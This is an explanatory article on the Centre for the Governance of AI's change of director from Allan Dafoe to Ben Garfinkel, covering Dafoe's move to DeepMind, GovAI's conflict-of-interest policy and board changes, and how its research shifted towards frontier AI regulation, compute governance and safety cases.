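# The change of leadership at the Centre for the Governance of AI, from Allan Dafoe to Ben Garfinkel

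## GovAI under Allan Dafoe and why he left for DeepMind

In 2021 Allan Dafoe, the founder and first director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), took a senior post at DeepMind, the London AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The University of Oxford, which housed GovAI, would not let him hold both appointments. GovAI left the university and became a nonprofit, with Ben Garfinkel as its director.

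GovAI works on AI governance, the study and design of the norms, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. It now describes itself as a think tank and has offices in Washington and London. In 2021 it was a small academic group inside the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research institute that studied humanity's long-term prospects and closed in April 2024. In its annual report for 2020, the last full calendar year under Dafoe, GovAI listed nine core researchers and 21 other affiliates and collaborators. Most of the evidence about the change of director comes from GovAI or from Dafoe himself. This evidence is good on dates, titles and stated intentions, but weaker on motives and on how well things went.

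### From a Yale research group to an Oxford centre

Accounts of GovAI give three founding years, 2016, 2017 and 2018, and each is defensible. The sequence of events is not in dispute. A Global Politics of AI Research Group began work at Yale University in 2016, a Governance of AI Program followed at Oxford in 2017, and the Centre for the Governance of AI succeeded both in 2018 as part of FHI. *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, GovAI's mid-2021 announcement, gives 2018 as the founding year and mentions the two earlier bodies only in a footnote, as predecessors. GovAI's present website starts with the Yale group in 2016, names Dafoe as founding director, and treats 2018 as the year when an existing group became an Oxford centre. Counting from the Oxford programme gives 2017. The choice depends on whether one means the people, who were together from 2016, or the centre,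 which dates from 2018 and which Oxford later declined to keep under a director with a second job.

For a time, the group had no settled name. At a 2017 conference in Boston, the host introduced Dafoe as an assistant professor at Yale and a research associate at Oxford's FHI, where he was helping to build an "AI Politics and Policy Group". The University of Oxford's *Showing articles associated with Allan Dafoe* gives his position as director of the "Governance of AI Program (GovAI)", so the programme already used the short name. GovAI credits Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute, with helping to co-found and lead it.

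Dafoe came to AI from the study of war and peace. At Yale, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*, he worked on peace among the great powers, including the causes of the "liberal peace" (the tendency of liberal states not to fight each other) and the role of reputation and honour as motives for war. His earliest academic interest bears more directly on his later career: technological determinism, the idea that technology drives social change more than people's choices do. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe said that he began his doctoral study at Cornell in a department where most scholars regarded determinism as a straw man. They were social constructivists, who reconstruct in detail how particular people came to build a bicycle or an aeroplane in one form rather than another, and who find human decisions at every step. Dafoe thought their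 methods suited those questions but could not explain large patterns, such as the decades-long regularity with which engineers have fitted more transistors onto a chip.

Dafoe's own explanation for such patterns was competition. A new technology doesn't by itself force anyone to do anything, but once one group adopts it and gains a military or economic advantage, others have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Efforts to resist this pressure may achieve nothing, because the system counteracts them. In slides from GovAI's early years, when he still gave his affiliation as Yale and FHI, Dafoe applied the same reasoning to AI under the heading "Corner-Cutting". He illustrated it with a January 2017 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, about a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers neglect safety.

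Garfinkel was a founding member of the Yale group. GovAI reported that by the time the nonprofit launched, he was a research fellow at FHI and head of its AI governance team. His training differs from Dafoe's. The Oxford Martin School's *Ben Garfinkel* lists physics, mathematics and philosophy at Yale, then doctoral study in international relations at Oxford. He works on AI and security, and on how to forecast the risks of a technology. In a 2020 podcast interview, he argued that the classic case for expecting an AI catastrophe relied on vaguely defined abstractions and toy thought experiments, though he still thought work on AI safety and governance was worth doing.

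### Why Dafoe went

By 2021 Dafoe already had close ties to DeepMind. The annual report for 2020 lists a paper on "cooperative AI", research on how to make AI systems able to cooperate and to help others cooperate. Dafoe was its first author, and six of his seven co-authors worked at DeepMind. GovAI had also organised a workshop on the subject with some of the same people at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Dafoe was informally advising Hassabis and Shane Legg, another of the company's founders, as well.

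When Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked Dafoe why he had left something that was going well, Dafoe answered that he had found he could do a lot of good by advising the two founders on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. He thought he could do more from inside the company. An employee understands a company's decisions better than an outsider, who sees only part of what is being decided and why. An employee can also reach many of the people who make those decisions, whereas Dafoe had access to two as an adviser.

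This reflected Dafoe's view that, in crises and at turning points in history, a great deal depends on the character of a few individuals and the ideas they already have when they must make a decision. He cited the musical *Hamilton* and its theme of who is in the room when decisions are made. If AI is probably the most important development in history, as he believes, and DeepMind is very likely to influence its course, then it is worth devoting a career to getting good ideas to DeepMind's leaders before they need them.

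Dafoe also argued that, besides informing powerful people, one can strengthen the position of those who have the right character for power. He looked for leaders who grasp the full stakes, care about safety, are competent enough to carry out their intentions (good intentions with "clumsy hands" can still end badly), and have the wisdom to make hard decisions under uncertainty. He judged that Hassabis and Legg had these qualities to an extreme degree. Someone could accept the case for advising DeepMind but reject this argument. Safety advice might be useful to whoever runs a leading laboratory, but strengthening one laboratory's leaders is useful only if they really are better than their rivals and a stronger DeepMind does not speed up the race.

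The second condition is in tension with Dafoe's scholarship. If competition compels firms and states to adopt whatever gives an advantage, it will compel the scrupulous ones too, and a chief executive's character may matter less than the pressure on the company. His remarks on determinism suggest a way to reconcile the two. He warned people who want to shape history against a naive model of what is possible, and urged them to put their effort where it has leverage and lasting effect. On that view, individuals can influence history at only a few moments, and the years in which companies build AGI are among them. The argument is coherent, but it rests on a judgement about timing that nobody can check in advance. Dafoe's theory of competition gives some reason to doubt that judgement, since the rivalry between AI developers is most intense in those years.

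Dafoe gave this account years after the move, while working at DeepMind, and part of it is praise for the people who ran the company. When GovAI announced the change in 2021, it described the DeepMind post as an opportunity that had arisen for Dafoe and did not discuss his motives. The joint paper supports his claim that he was already working closely with the company. His judgment of the founders' characters has no similar support, though there is no particular reason to think it insincere. All the reasons he gave were for joining DeepMind, not for giving up GovAI, which he did not set out to do.

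A change of leadership at the company has since tested Dafoe's reliance on particular people. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Hassabis gave up the role of chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind (the company's name since 2023) and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, and reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The person in charge of building the models is therefore no longer one of the two whose character Dafoe vouched for. This weakens his reasoning less than it might seem to, because Hassabis moved towards AGI strategy, one of the subjects on which Dafoe had been advising him, and Legg was leading the company's AGI Safety Council in the spring of 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). But it is now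 less certain how far that kind of strategy governs what the company builds and releases.

### What he went to do

Dafoe's first team at DeepMind was the Long-Term AI Strategy and Governance Team, whose remit was close to GovAI's. In a hiring notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, vishal, posting for DeepMind, wrote that the team mapped AI's risks and opportunities "from a long-term global perspective" and looked for actions, norms and institutional structures that would improve decisions about advanced AI. The team wanted political scientists, economists, historians, philosophers and specialists in institutional design, as well as people with technical knowledge.

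The difference was that Dafoe would work closer to engineers at DeepMind. In a comment under the same notice, a leader of DeepMind's technical AGI safety work said that governance research and alignment research (on getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend) depended on each other, and that the company wanted to design mechanisms for both together. A rule against releasing any model that can help an amateur make a pathogen, for example, works only if there are good tests for that ability, and a university group without access to unreleased models is badly placed to develop them.

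By 2024 the team had a new name, Frontier Safety and Governance, and a more practical job. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the work had three pillars:

- Frontier safety covered tests for dangerous capabilities, forecasts of when such capabilities would arrive, and ways to reduce and manage the risks.
- Frontier governance meant advice on norms, policies, regulations and institutions, with safety especially in view.
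- Frontier planning looked further ahead, to considerations that might arise on the way to AGI, and passed the results to Google DeepMind, to Google and to the public.

He described the team as "quite small" and dependent on partners elsewhere in the company, among them the technical safety, responsibility and policy teams.

The most concrete product of the safety pillar is Google's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's written policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and what it will do when they appear. In a 2026 job advertisement, Google explained how it uses risk modelling in the framework. Staff work out how severe a threat a model could pose and which safeguards would suit that threat, then judge whether the remaining risk is low enough for a given kind of deployment. A model might therefore be acceptable for one use but not for another. Google also conceded that the assessment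 of frontier risks was still "nascent".

It is hard to say how much of the Framework is Dafoe's doing. In the interview he said that his team's safety work had "led to" it. Google DeepMind's September 2024 advertisement for the team used the more modest phrase "help build", which fits better with a small group that shared the work with several others. In his July 2024 biography, Dafoe wrote that he oversaw work on dangerous-capability evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation protocols, as well as strategy, policy and governance for frontier AI. Either way, his team was now helping to decide what one company's tests should be, whereas a GovAI paper could recommend that companies test their models before release.

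The emphasis has since shifted again. In spring 2026 the company was recruiting for a Frontier Strategy and Governance Team, without "Safety" in the name. According to Google DeepMind's *Researcher, Frontier Strategy & Governance*, the team conducts research, briefs senior leadership on priorities for AGI governance and runs strategic initiatives with the policy, safety and responsibility teams. Briefings and recommendations for leadership come first in the list of duties. The company also asked for memos that busy decision makers can digest, and for people who know about forecasting, geopolitics, international security or the history of technology. This is very close to the work of advising decision makers that Dafoe had given as his reason for joining.

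The team's duties still include safety research, in projects on the "governance, safety, and security of advanced AI". But another team now does at least some of the risk measurement. Another 2026 advertisement, Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment*, describes a risk assessment team within the AGI Safety and Alignment Team that covers loss of control, automated machine-learning research, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether that work moved there from Dafoe's team or developed separately. The newer name of Dafoe's team was still in use on 25 July 2026, when Google posted *Researcher, Frontier Strategy and Governance, DeepMind*.

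These name changes explain why sources give Dafoe different titles. GovAI's *Team* lists his current one, Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance at Google DeepMind. An older GovAI profile, *Allan Dafoe*, still lists the title he used in 2024, Director of Frontier Safety and Governance, as does the Oxford Martin School.

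## How the directorship passed to Ben Garfinkel and how Dafoe's ties were handled

Dafoe signed GovAI's *Annual Report 2020* as director of GovAI and as an associate professor and senior research fellow at Oxford. When the university ruled out a dual appointment, it also told GovAI that its status as an Oxford research centre depended on Dafoe's post there. GovAI disclosed this in its mid-2021 announcement but gave no reason for the ruling.

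Oxford did tolerate some outside work. Garfinkel kept his FHI fellowship when he took charge of the nonprofit a few months later. In its announcement, GovAI said it expected him and four other FHI staff to be prominently involved in the new organisation, subject to the university's approval. Judging by how Oxford treated the others, it probably objected to Dafoe holding a senior post at a company, or to the amount of his time the post would take, rather than to second jobs in general.

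GovAI could perhaps have looked for another director with an Oxford post and tried to remain a university centre, but it did not mention that option. It wrote that it had "opted" to become a nonprofit in response to Oxford's constraints, and that it had considered setting one up before. Its reasons were that a nonprofit would have much lower administrative overheads and more room to expand, and that most of its members already worked elsewhere, at other universities, companies and think tanks. GovAI had an obvious motive to present the loss of its university status as an opportunity, but the last reason holds up. Two of the team leads it named that autumn, the economist Anton Korinek and the political scientist Robert Trager, were professors at American universities. Dafoe's job offer determined when GovAI left Oxford, but GovAI also had some reasons of its own to leave.

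The date of GovAI's independence is harder to establish. The EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *Centre for the Governance of AI* gives June 2021. That is early, since the announcement described a nonprofit that GovAI had yet to set up, with no board or secure funding. GovAI relaunched on 29 October 2021 and remained under the legal authority of a sponsoring charity until 2024.

### An objection to the first plan

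GovAI announced that Dafoe would "continue as a co-leader of the organisation" but named no other leader. It listed Garfinkel second among five FHI staff, after the philosopher Toby Ord, and gave no sign that he would be in charge.

GovAI had posted the announcement on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a discussion site for a movement concerned with how to do the most good. A commenter called ofer asked how an organisation co-led by a DeepMind employee could study the regulation of AI companies. Many possible regulations would affect Alphabet's share price. In ofer's view, this created a severe conflict of interest over anything GovAI did, or avoided doing, about regulation. Regulation was central to GovAI's work. The questions in its research agenda, which ofer quoted, included when the state should step in, what tools it could use to "exert control over AI companies", and whether governments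 might come to treat AI development as a matter of national security.

The original comment also wrongly stated that Alphabet had a legal obligation to try to maximise its share price, a claim that ofer withdrew in January 2022 as "somewhere between inaccurate and wrong". But the objection does not depend on that claim. Even without any legal duty to shareholders, a senior employee can have an interest in the company's success and find it awkward to publish work that would cost the company money.

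GovAI replied that it would continue to study regulation and had not yet decided how to manage conflicts of interest. Likely measures included preventing any one sector (industry, policy or academia) from supplying a majority of the board, and having people recuse themselves when they had a clear conflict over a job candidate or a piece of research. Its example of such research was a hypothetical ranking of how responsibly various AI laboratories were behaving. GovAI added that most of its collaborators would have other employers and that it would not manage them closely.

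Recusal works well for the cases GovAI had in mind, such as a DeepMind employee staying out of the decision to publish a paper that criticises DeepMind. It works much less well for the other half of ofer's worry, about what GovAI might avoid doing. A leader influences which questions an organisation takes up, whom it hires and which projects it drops, often without a specific decision to withdraw from. A co-leader who stepped back from everything related to regulating AI companies would have had little left to lead. GovAI's loose ties to its collaborators limited Dafoe's power over what they wrote, but also meant that many of the people working under GovAI's name had outside employers with interests of their own.

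GovAI's other defence was its record. It wrote that most of its policy work had been "(small c) conservative" and had seldom judged whether there should be more or less regulation, or praised particular companies. This defence is weaker than it looks, because Dafoe had built up that record while employed by universities, so it could not show what would happen once DeepMind paid him. Alphabet also had a clear stake in some of the papers GovAI offered as examples. One was the report on the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI companies commit in advance to share extraordinarily large profits. Another surveyed the legal tools with which the US government could shape AI research and deployment. An outsider also could not tell from GovAI's reluctance to criticise particular companies whether it would be careful or conflicted, since one would expect the same reluctance from either kind of group.

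### Garfinkel takes over

When GovAI relaunched in October, the plan had changed. Garfinkel led the organisation as Acting Director. Dafoe had the title of President, and GovAI described his role as advising the organisation and collaborating on research. He also joined a new advisory board with four others:

- Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that became GovAI's largest funder.
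- Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur.
- Toby Ord was the FHI philosopher from the earlier list.
- Helen Toner worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University.

None of GovAI's accounts explains the change. In GovAI's annual report, published on 5 January 2022, Garfinkel wrote only that he had "stepped into the role of Acting Director" after five years in the organisation, and that Dafoe had "shifted into the role of President". He did not mention the earlier plan for co-leadership. The objection on the forum came before the relaunch and may have had some influence, but the difficulty of running one organisation while building a team at another may have mattered as much.

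Garfinkel called the transition GovAI's main priority for 2021. He gave much of the credit to three colleagues, Markus Anderljung, Alexis Carlier and Anne le Roux, who over several months completed the exit from the University of Oxford and reorganised the management structure. GovAI nonetheless stayed in the same Oxford building as FHI.

The new arrangement did more to address the conflict of interest than anything in GovAI's reply, because the person with day-to-day control no longer worked for an AI company. GovAI's written policy gives Garfinkel final authority within the organisation. He sets its overall direction and signs off on all sufficiently consequential decisions, except those that belong more properly to the advisory board or the trustees of the sponsoring charity.

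But in the same policy, GovAI described Dafoe, who had given up executive control, as chair of its advisory board. Although the board's recommendations were not yet binding, GovAI had committed to following them and planned to make the board its trustees once it became a separate charity. No minutes or other records show how the board used its influence, or whether Dafoe ever withdrew from a discussion.

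Two of the other advisers, Toner and McCauley, sat on the board of OpenAI, a rival of Dafoe's employer, until November 2023. In principle this was as relevant to research on AI regulation as Dafoe's job was, though they were outside directors, not employees. GovAI's policy discusses only Dafoe's dual role by name.

### The written policy

At the relaunch, GovAI announced that its new website set out its approach to conflicts of interest, and invited comments, particularly from ofer. The policy's recusal rule went further than the summer's reply. GovAI would ask team members and affiliates to recuse themselves from decisions in which they had "moderate or strong" conflicts of interest. Those with strong conflicts would also have to avoid giving opinions or other input that could plausibly bias the decision. This second requirement matters for someone in Dafoe's position because a founder can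 sway a decision without taking part in it.

The policy does not specify who judges whether a conflict is moderate or strong, and GovAI did not promise to publish a list of interests or report when someone stepped aside. The rule names team members and affiliates but not advisers, though GovAI presumably meant it to cover Dafoe, since it comes right after the passage on his dual role.

In the version ofer read, GovAI said it did "not currently accept funding from private companies" and would refuse donations it believed might compromise its independence or accuracy. Ofer welcomed this but asked for more, because the word "currently" allowed for company funding later, and the mere possibility of such funding can influence what an organisation writes now. Ofer also found it unclear whether "private" companies included publicly listed ones such as Alphabet. Wanting a donation can distort an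 organisation's judgement of whether it threatens independence, so ofer suggested that every board member should have to approve any donation from outside the effective altruism movement. To support the general worry, ofer recommended an interview about a paper that compares the technology industry's influence on universities with that of the tobacco industry.

A later version of the policy settles one of these points by referring to "for-profit organisations", which plainly includes Alphabet, but it keeps the word "currently" and does not adopt the unanimous vote. The ban removes DeepMind's most direct way to influence GovAI as an institution. It does not affect Dafoe's salary, which ofer had first asked about.

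In January 2022 the same commenter, ofer, asked about an unfamiliar donor that had given through an intermediary called Effective Giving. GovAI answered that it had removed the donor's name from its annual report because the donor wished to remain anonymous. It said the donor was a nonprofit whose money came from outside the AI industry. This assurance is relevant, but outsiders cannot check it without knowing who the donor is.

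GovAI's research later came close to its own hypothetical example. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), its researchers designed a rubric for grading AI companies' safety frameworks, such as the one Dafoe's team had helped to build at Google, and GovAI gave some companies feedback on theirs. A grading rubric is not a ranking, and Dafoe left GovAI's board during 2024. Still, GovAI had promised recusals for this kind of project in 2021, and the report does not record whether anyone recused themselves or which companies received feedback.

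### Later titles and the 2024 board

Garfinkel was Acting Director for at least a year and a half. In May 2023, the podcast interview notes *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance* (Moorhouse and Righetti, 2023) still gave him that title and described him as a research fellow at Oxford. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) lists him as Director in its staff list, which was current as of May 2024. GovAI therefore dropped "Acting" during those twelve months, or a little earlier if the podcast's hosts used an old biography. The undated conflict-of-interest policy also calls him Director.

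GovAI still listed Garfinkel as Director on its team page in August 2025, but he signed its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), written at the start of 2026, as Executive Director. His job description, to set the organisation's direction and make key decisions, is word for word the same as a year earlier, so the new title does not seem to have brought new powers. By then GovAI also had directors of talent, of operations, and of policy and research, and may have wanted to distinguish its head from them.

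Dafoe was still President in May 2024. Later that year GovAI separated from its sponsor and replaced the advisory board with a formal board of directors, which has legal responsibility for the organisation. Ord, Toner and McCauley moved to the new board, while Dafoe and Cotra left. GovAI thanked the two for three years of service and gave no reason for their departure. Dafoe was the adviser who worked for an AI company, and Cotra was the one who worked for the largest funder. Cotra's position had raised a separate question of independence that the forum exchange had not covered.

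After vetting dozens of candidates, GovAI invited two academics to fill the gaps. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies technology and the rise and fall of great powers, had been a GovAI affiliate at the relaunch and had written papers with Dafoe. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI at Cambridge, had co-authored a 2023 GovAI report on open-source AI models.

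The board only partly matched what GovAI had told ofer in 2021. No director worked for a leading AI developer, which addressed the main concern. But three of the five (Ding, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Ord) held university posts, giving academia the kind of majority GovAI had said it wanted to avoid. An academic majority threatens research on regulating companies much less than an industry majority would. By November 2026 GovAI listed four directors, and Ord was not among them.

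Descriptions of Dafoe as a member of GovAI's board are therefore out of date, though some remain online. For example, GovAI's conflict-of-interest policy still describes him as chair of the advisers and GovAI as a sponsored project. Ofer pointed out in January 2022 that the page was out of date, and GovAI agreed that it needed updating.

GovAI has listed Dafoe as an affiliate since at least August 2025, with no stated duties or authority. He is one of 26 affiliates and adjunct fellows on the November 2026 list, and one of four who work at Google DeepMind. The others are Joslyn Barnhart, who led applied research at GovAI when it relaunched; William Isaac, DeepMind's head of ethics research; and Andrew Trask, who also leads OpenMined. The policy's recusal rule applies to affiliates, so it formally covers all four.

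## What GovAI studied before and after the change

Dafoe was GovAI's director and most frequent author, so his departure was bound to affect its research. In his last years there, GovAI published mostly academic work, much of it on international relations. By 2023 its researchers were writing mainly about frontier AI, for governments and companies that had to decide how to respond to it. The publication lists in GovAI's annual reports show the change clearly, although GovAI chose what to list.

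### Research under Dafoe

In GovAI's report for 2020, Dafoe wrote that GovAI should acquire a "diverse portfolio of expertise" because the technical and geopolitical nature of the problem was highly uncertain. Some of the resulting papers had no direct connection to AI. "The Suffragist Peace", for example, argued that women's votes help to explain why democracies seldom fight each other, and two other papers used survey experiments to study how states coerce and provoke one another.

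Other papers applied the same kind of thinking to AI. Jeffrey Ding and Dafoe asked what makes an asset "strategic", meaning that it deserves attention from the highest levels of the state. Toby Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether publishing AI research helps people who would misuse it more than those who would defend against them. Disclosing a software flaw often favours the defenders, but Shevlane and Dafoe argued that one cannot assume the same of AI research.

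The best example of GovAI's historical work is a March 2021 report by Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe on the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. They studied the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about other powerful technologies. According to GovAI's summary, they found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens human existence, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". The findings could help a government official judge what to expect of an AI treaty, but not decide its terms.

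The 2021 list also has four papers on economics, all co-written by Anton Korinek. He co-wrote two with the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz, about how automation could widen inequality and harm developing countries, and policies to prevent this. Two survey papers drew on answers from 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. One covered their views on the ethics and governance of AI, and the other covered where they would be willing to live and work. Two more papers continued Dafoe's work on cooperative AI.

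### Who wrote the papers

The table shows how much of this research was Dafoe's own, based on a count of the publications in the main lists of three annual reports. It leaves out essays, opinion articles and the separate lists of affiliates' papers.

| Year | Publications | Naming Dafoe | Naming Garfinkel | Most frequent author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 17 | 13 | 2 | Dafoe (13) |
| 2021 | 24 | 13 | 2 | Dafoe (13) |
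| 2025 | 28 | 0 | 2 | Sam Manning (7) |

Almost all of the 2021 list dates from Dafoe's time as director, since only four entries are dated after October, when GovAI relaunched. GovAI's team only contributed to some of the papers listed. GovAI wrote summaries only for the 16 that it had led or whose first author was on its team, and Dafoe was an author of ten of those. His share of GovAI's own projects was therefore a little higher than his share of the whole list.

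Neither Garfinkel nor anyone else took Dafoe's place as an author. Dafoe had been on more than half of the entries, whereas the most frequent author in 2025, Manning, an economist of labour and automation, was on a quarter. In 2021 Garfinkel wrote a report on new cryptographic technologies and their possible political effects, and co-wrote the review of US policy tools with seven others. In 2025 he co-wrote a paper with several others on how outsiders could check whether AI companies follow their safety frameworks, and was one of the many writers of the *International AI Safety Report*.

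The count cannot show who chose the topics. A director can shape research through hiring and approval without being named as an author, and a senior academic's name can appear on a paper that a junior colleague conceived. The boundary between the lists also changed. A paper by Philip Trammell and Korinek on economic growth appears among the affiliates' work in the 2020 report and on the main list a year later. Six of the 2025 entries name only some of their authors, so Dafoe's count of zero is a minimum. The count also gives a short solo report the same weight as one with 44 authors.

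The change of leadership helps to explain why international relations research shrank. Dafoe, Ding or both wrote or co-wrote all seven papers under that heading in 2021. After Dafoe went to DeepMind and Ding was no longer a regular author, almost no one was left to write more.

### The turn to frontier AI

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) addressed whether there should be more regulation, a question GovAI had mostly avoided. It concluded that industry self-regulation was unlikely to be enough and that governments would have to intervene.

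"Frontier AI Regulation" defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. It used "could" because many of its proposed safeguards have to be in place before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. The definition leaves out narrow systems, such as one that designs toxic molecules, which the paper suggested more targeted rules could cover. The paper acknowledged that its definition was not precise enough to use in law and suggested that, as a first approximation, regulators look at models trained with more than some very large amount of computing power.

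They gave three reasons why such models are hard to regulate:

- Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers may not notice them.
- Once a model is in wide use, it is difficult to prevent people from misusing it.
- Capabilities can spread quickly to people who will ignore any safeguards, for instance when a developer releases a model openly.

A regulator who acts only after release may therefore be too late. Anderljung and colleagues proposed a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting requirements for developers, and a way to enforce the standards. Enforcement could involve voluntary certification, an authority that punishes violations, or a licence requirement for deploying a frontier model and perhaps even for developing one. The first standards would require developers to assess risks before release, let outside experts examine the model, base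 deployment decisions on the results, and keep watching for new dangers afterwards.

Neither Dafoe nor Garfinkel was an author, though the paper thanks both for comments. Only four of the 24 authors gave GovAI as an affiliation, while eight listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research lab. Three of the six lead authors worked at OpenAI or DeepMind, including Joslyn Barnhart, who had been at GovAI. Employees of these companies helped write a case for regulating them, but this is weak evidence that the proposal ran against the companies' interests, because licensing can protect established firms by making it harder for new ones to enter the market. The paper also states that being listed as an author did not imply agreement with every claim.

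Two months earlier, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) had reported a survey of experts on what AI companies should do. Of the 92 people invited from companies, universities and civil society, 51 replied. Each rated up to 50 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average rating was 1.39, and on average 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement. Support reached 98% for several practices, including risk assessments before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities and audits of models by third parties.

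The researchers chose respondents for their expertise and drew many of the statements from things companies already did or planned to do. Both choices made agreement more likely, and respondents could endorse a practice without considering its drawbacks. Respondents from the companies were the most favourable, averaging 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. Agreement was weakest where a practice would interfere with competition, as Dafoe's theory of competition would predict. The statement that a company should notify its rivals scored only 0.4, and 16.2% of respondents disagreed with the most contested statement, that companies should avoid sudden jumps in capability.

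Garfinkel co-authored this survey. Surveys had been a GovAI speciality under Dafoe, but this one had a different purpose. Schuett and colleagues described a simple path in which companies try out practices, the best ones become accepted, standards bodies adopt them, and legislators write them into law. They meant the survey to help the best practices become accepted.

### Computing hardware, safety cases and agents

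GovAI also worked on compute governance, which uses control over computing hardware, or information about it, as a tool of AI policy. Hardware suits this purpose better than data or algorithms because officials can detect and measure it, suppliers can deny it to particular customers, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. One paper proposed that cloud companies verify the identities of their largest customers, much as banks do. At least eight of the 37 publications listed in GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* concern computing hardware or its suppliers.

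Lennart Heim, who had first come to GovAI on a fellowship, co-wrote seven of those eight. He left for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, before the report appeared. By 2025 GovAI no longer listed compute as one of its areas of work, though its researchers still wrote about data centres and about rules that apply above a given amount of training compute. Heim's departure may have affected GovAI's compute research in the same way that Dafoe's affected its work on international relations.

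In 2024 GovAI's researchers asked less about whether to regulate frontier AI and more about how a company could show that a model was safe enough. They adapted the safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, from industries where failures can kill people. According to GovAI, one template sets out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak at cyberattacks to raise the risk much. Once models are capable enough, that argument fails and the developer has to show that its safeguards work. Another paper considered what happens when so many groups can build advanced AI that restrictions are no longer effective. It recommended that society also prepare to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and repair the damage.

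Luca Righetti's December 2025 report on bioterrorism differs most from the earlier style. It is an example of threat modelling, which means working out step by step how an AI system could contribute to a specific harm and how likely that is. AI companies test whether their systems can help with dangerous biology, but these tests don't measure how many more attacks to expect. Righetti built a simple model to estimate that number from a test score, using historical cases, experts' estimates and the frequency of comparable events.

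The central scenario assumes that AI raises the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and that it also enables them to plan a worrying attack. GovAI reported that, under these assumptions, the annual probability that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Righetti estimated that this increase would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, equivalent to about $100 billion. Dividing the deaths by the increase in probability gives an average of roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the estimate depends heavily on rare but enormous disasters.

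Six subject-matter experts and five "superforecasters", people with excellent records of prediction, reviewed the report and arrived at similar median estimates. All of them were very uncertain, and their agreement does not make up for the lack of good data. The model's main advantage is that a critic can change one assumption and see what follows, which was not possible with the broad arguments about AI catastrophe that Garfinkel had criticised in 2020.

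AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, became another large subject. Alan Chan and co-authors proposed "agent infrastructure", shared technical systems outside the agents that would identify who is responsible for an agent, shape its dealings with others, and detect and remedy harm. For example, a website could use an extension of existing login systems to check that an agent placing an order is acting for a real person.

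### What continued and what moved out

The economics research continued after the change of director and became more empirical. In 2023 GovAI hired Manning as its first staff researcher on how automation affects labour. In 2025 Manning and others estimated that language models could directly help with 17% of the average American company's tasks, and with 47% if companies partly built them into their other software. Manning was also on a team that ran a randomised trial of AI tools for legal work and found productivity gains of 34% to 140% on most of the tasks it tested.

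Survey research also continued, partly because the same people stayed. Noemi Dreksler co-wrote both 2021 surveys of AI researchers, the 2023 expert survey, and a 2025 study of what local officials in the United States think about AI.

Work on cooperative AI largely moved outside GovAI. Garfinkel wrote in GovAI's report for 2021 that *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, the 2020 paper by Dafoe and colleagues, had led to the creation of the $15 million Cooperative AI Foundation. With its own funder, the field depended less on GovAI. Some of its questions came up again with AI agents, which have to deal with one another. Jesse Clifton, who had written about cooperative AI with Dafoe in 2021, co-wrote a large 2025 report on the risks of many interacting AI systems.

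GovAI also kept writing papers with DeepMind staff, as it had when Dafoe was at Oxford. Besides *Frontier AI Regulation*, its 2023 list includes two papers led by DeepMind staff, Lewis Ho's on international institutions for AI and Shevlane's on testing models for extreme risks. Shevlane had been one of the five FHI staff whom GovAI expected to join the new nonprofit in 2021. For papers with many authors, including these two, the list names only the first, so it does not show how often Dafoe contributed.

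### Why the research changed

GovAI's turn towards policy started before Garfinkel took charge. In mid-2021, while Dafoe was still director, GovAI wrote that its work had mostly been "fairly foundational" but that research with concrete advice for policymakers had been increasing for one to two years. It said this was because the field was maturing, policymakers increasingly wanted to regulate AI, and some of its own people were interested in policy. In 2020, for instance, GovAI had sent the European Commission recommendations on its AI strategy.

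The turn was already under way before public interest surged after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. That August, *Future of Compute Review* (Heim and Anderljung, 2022) responded to a British government call for evidence on computing. But the volume of work rose most in 2023. GovAI's index of its short analyses has one item from 2021, two from 2022 and eleven from 2023, the year in which governments began to ask for this sort of work in earnest. If Garfinkel's appointment had been the main cause, one would expect more of the increase in 2022.

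At DeepMind, Dafoe too went on to work on tests for dangerous capabilities and on a safety framework, so GovAI would probably have taken up many of the same subjects if he had stayed. He might, however, have kept more work on war and diplomacy.

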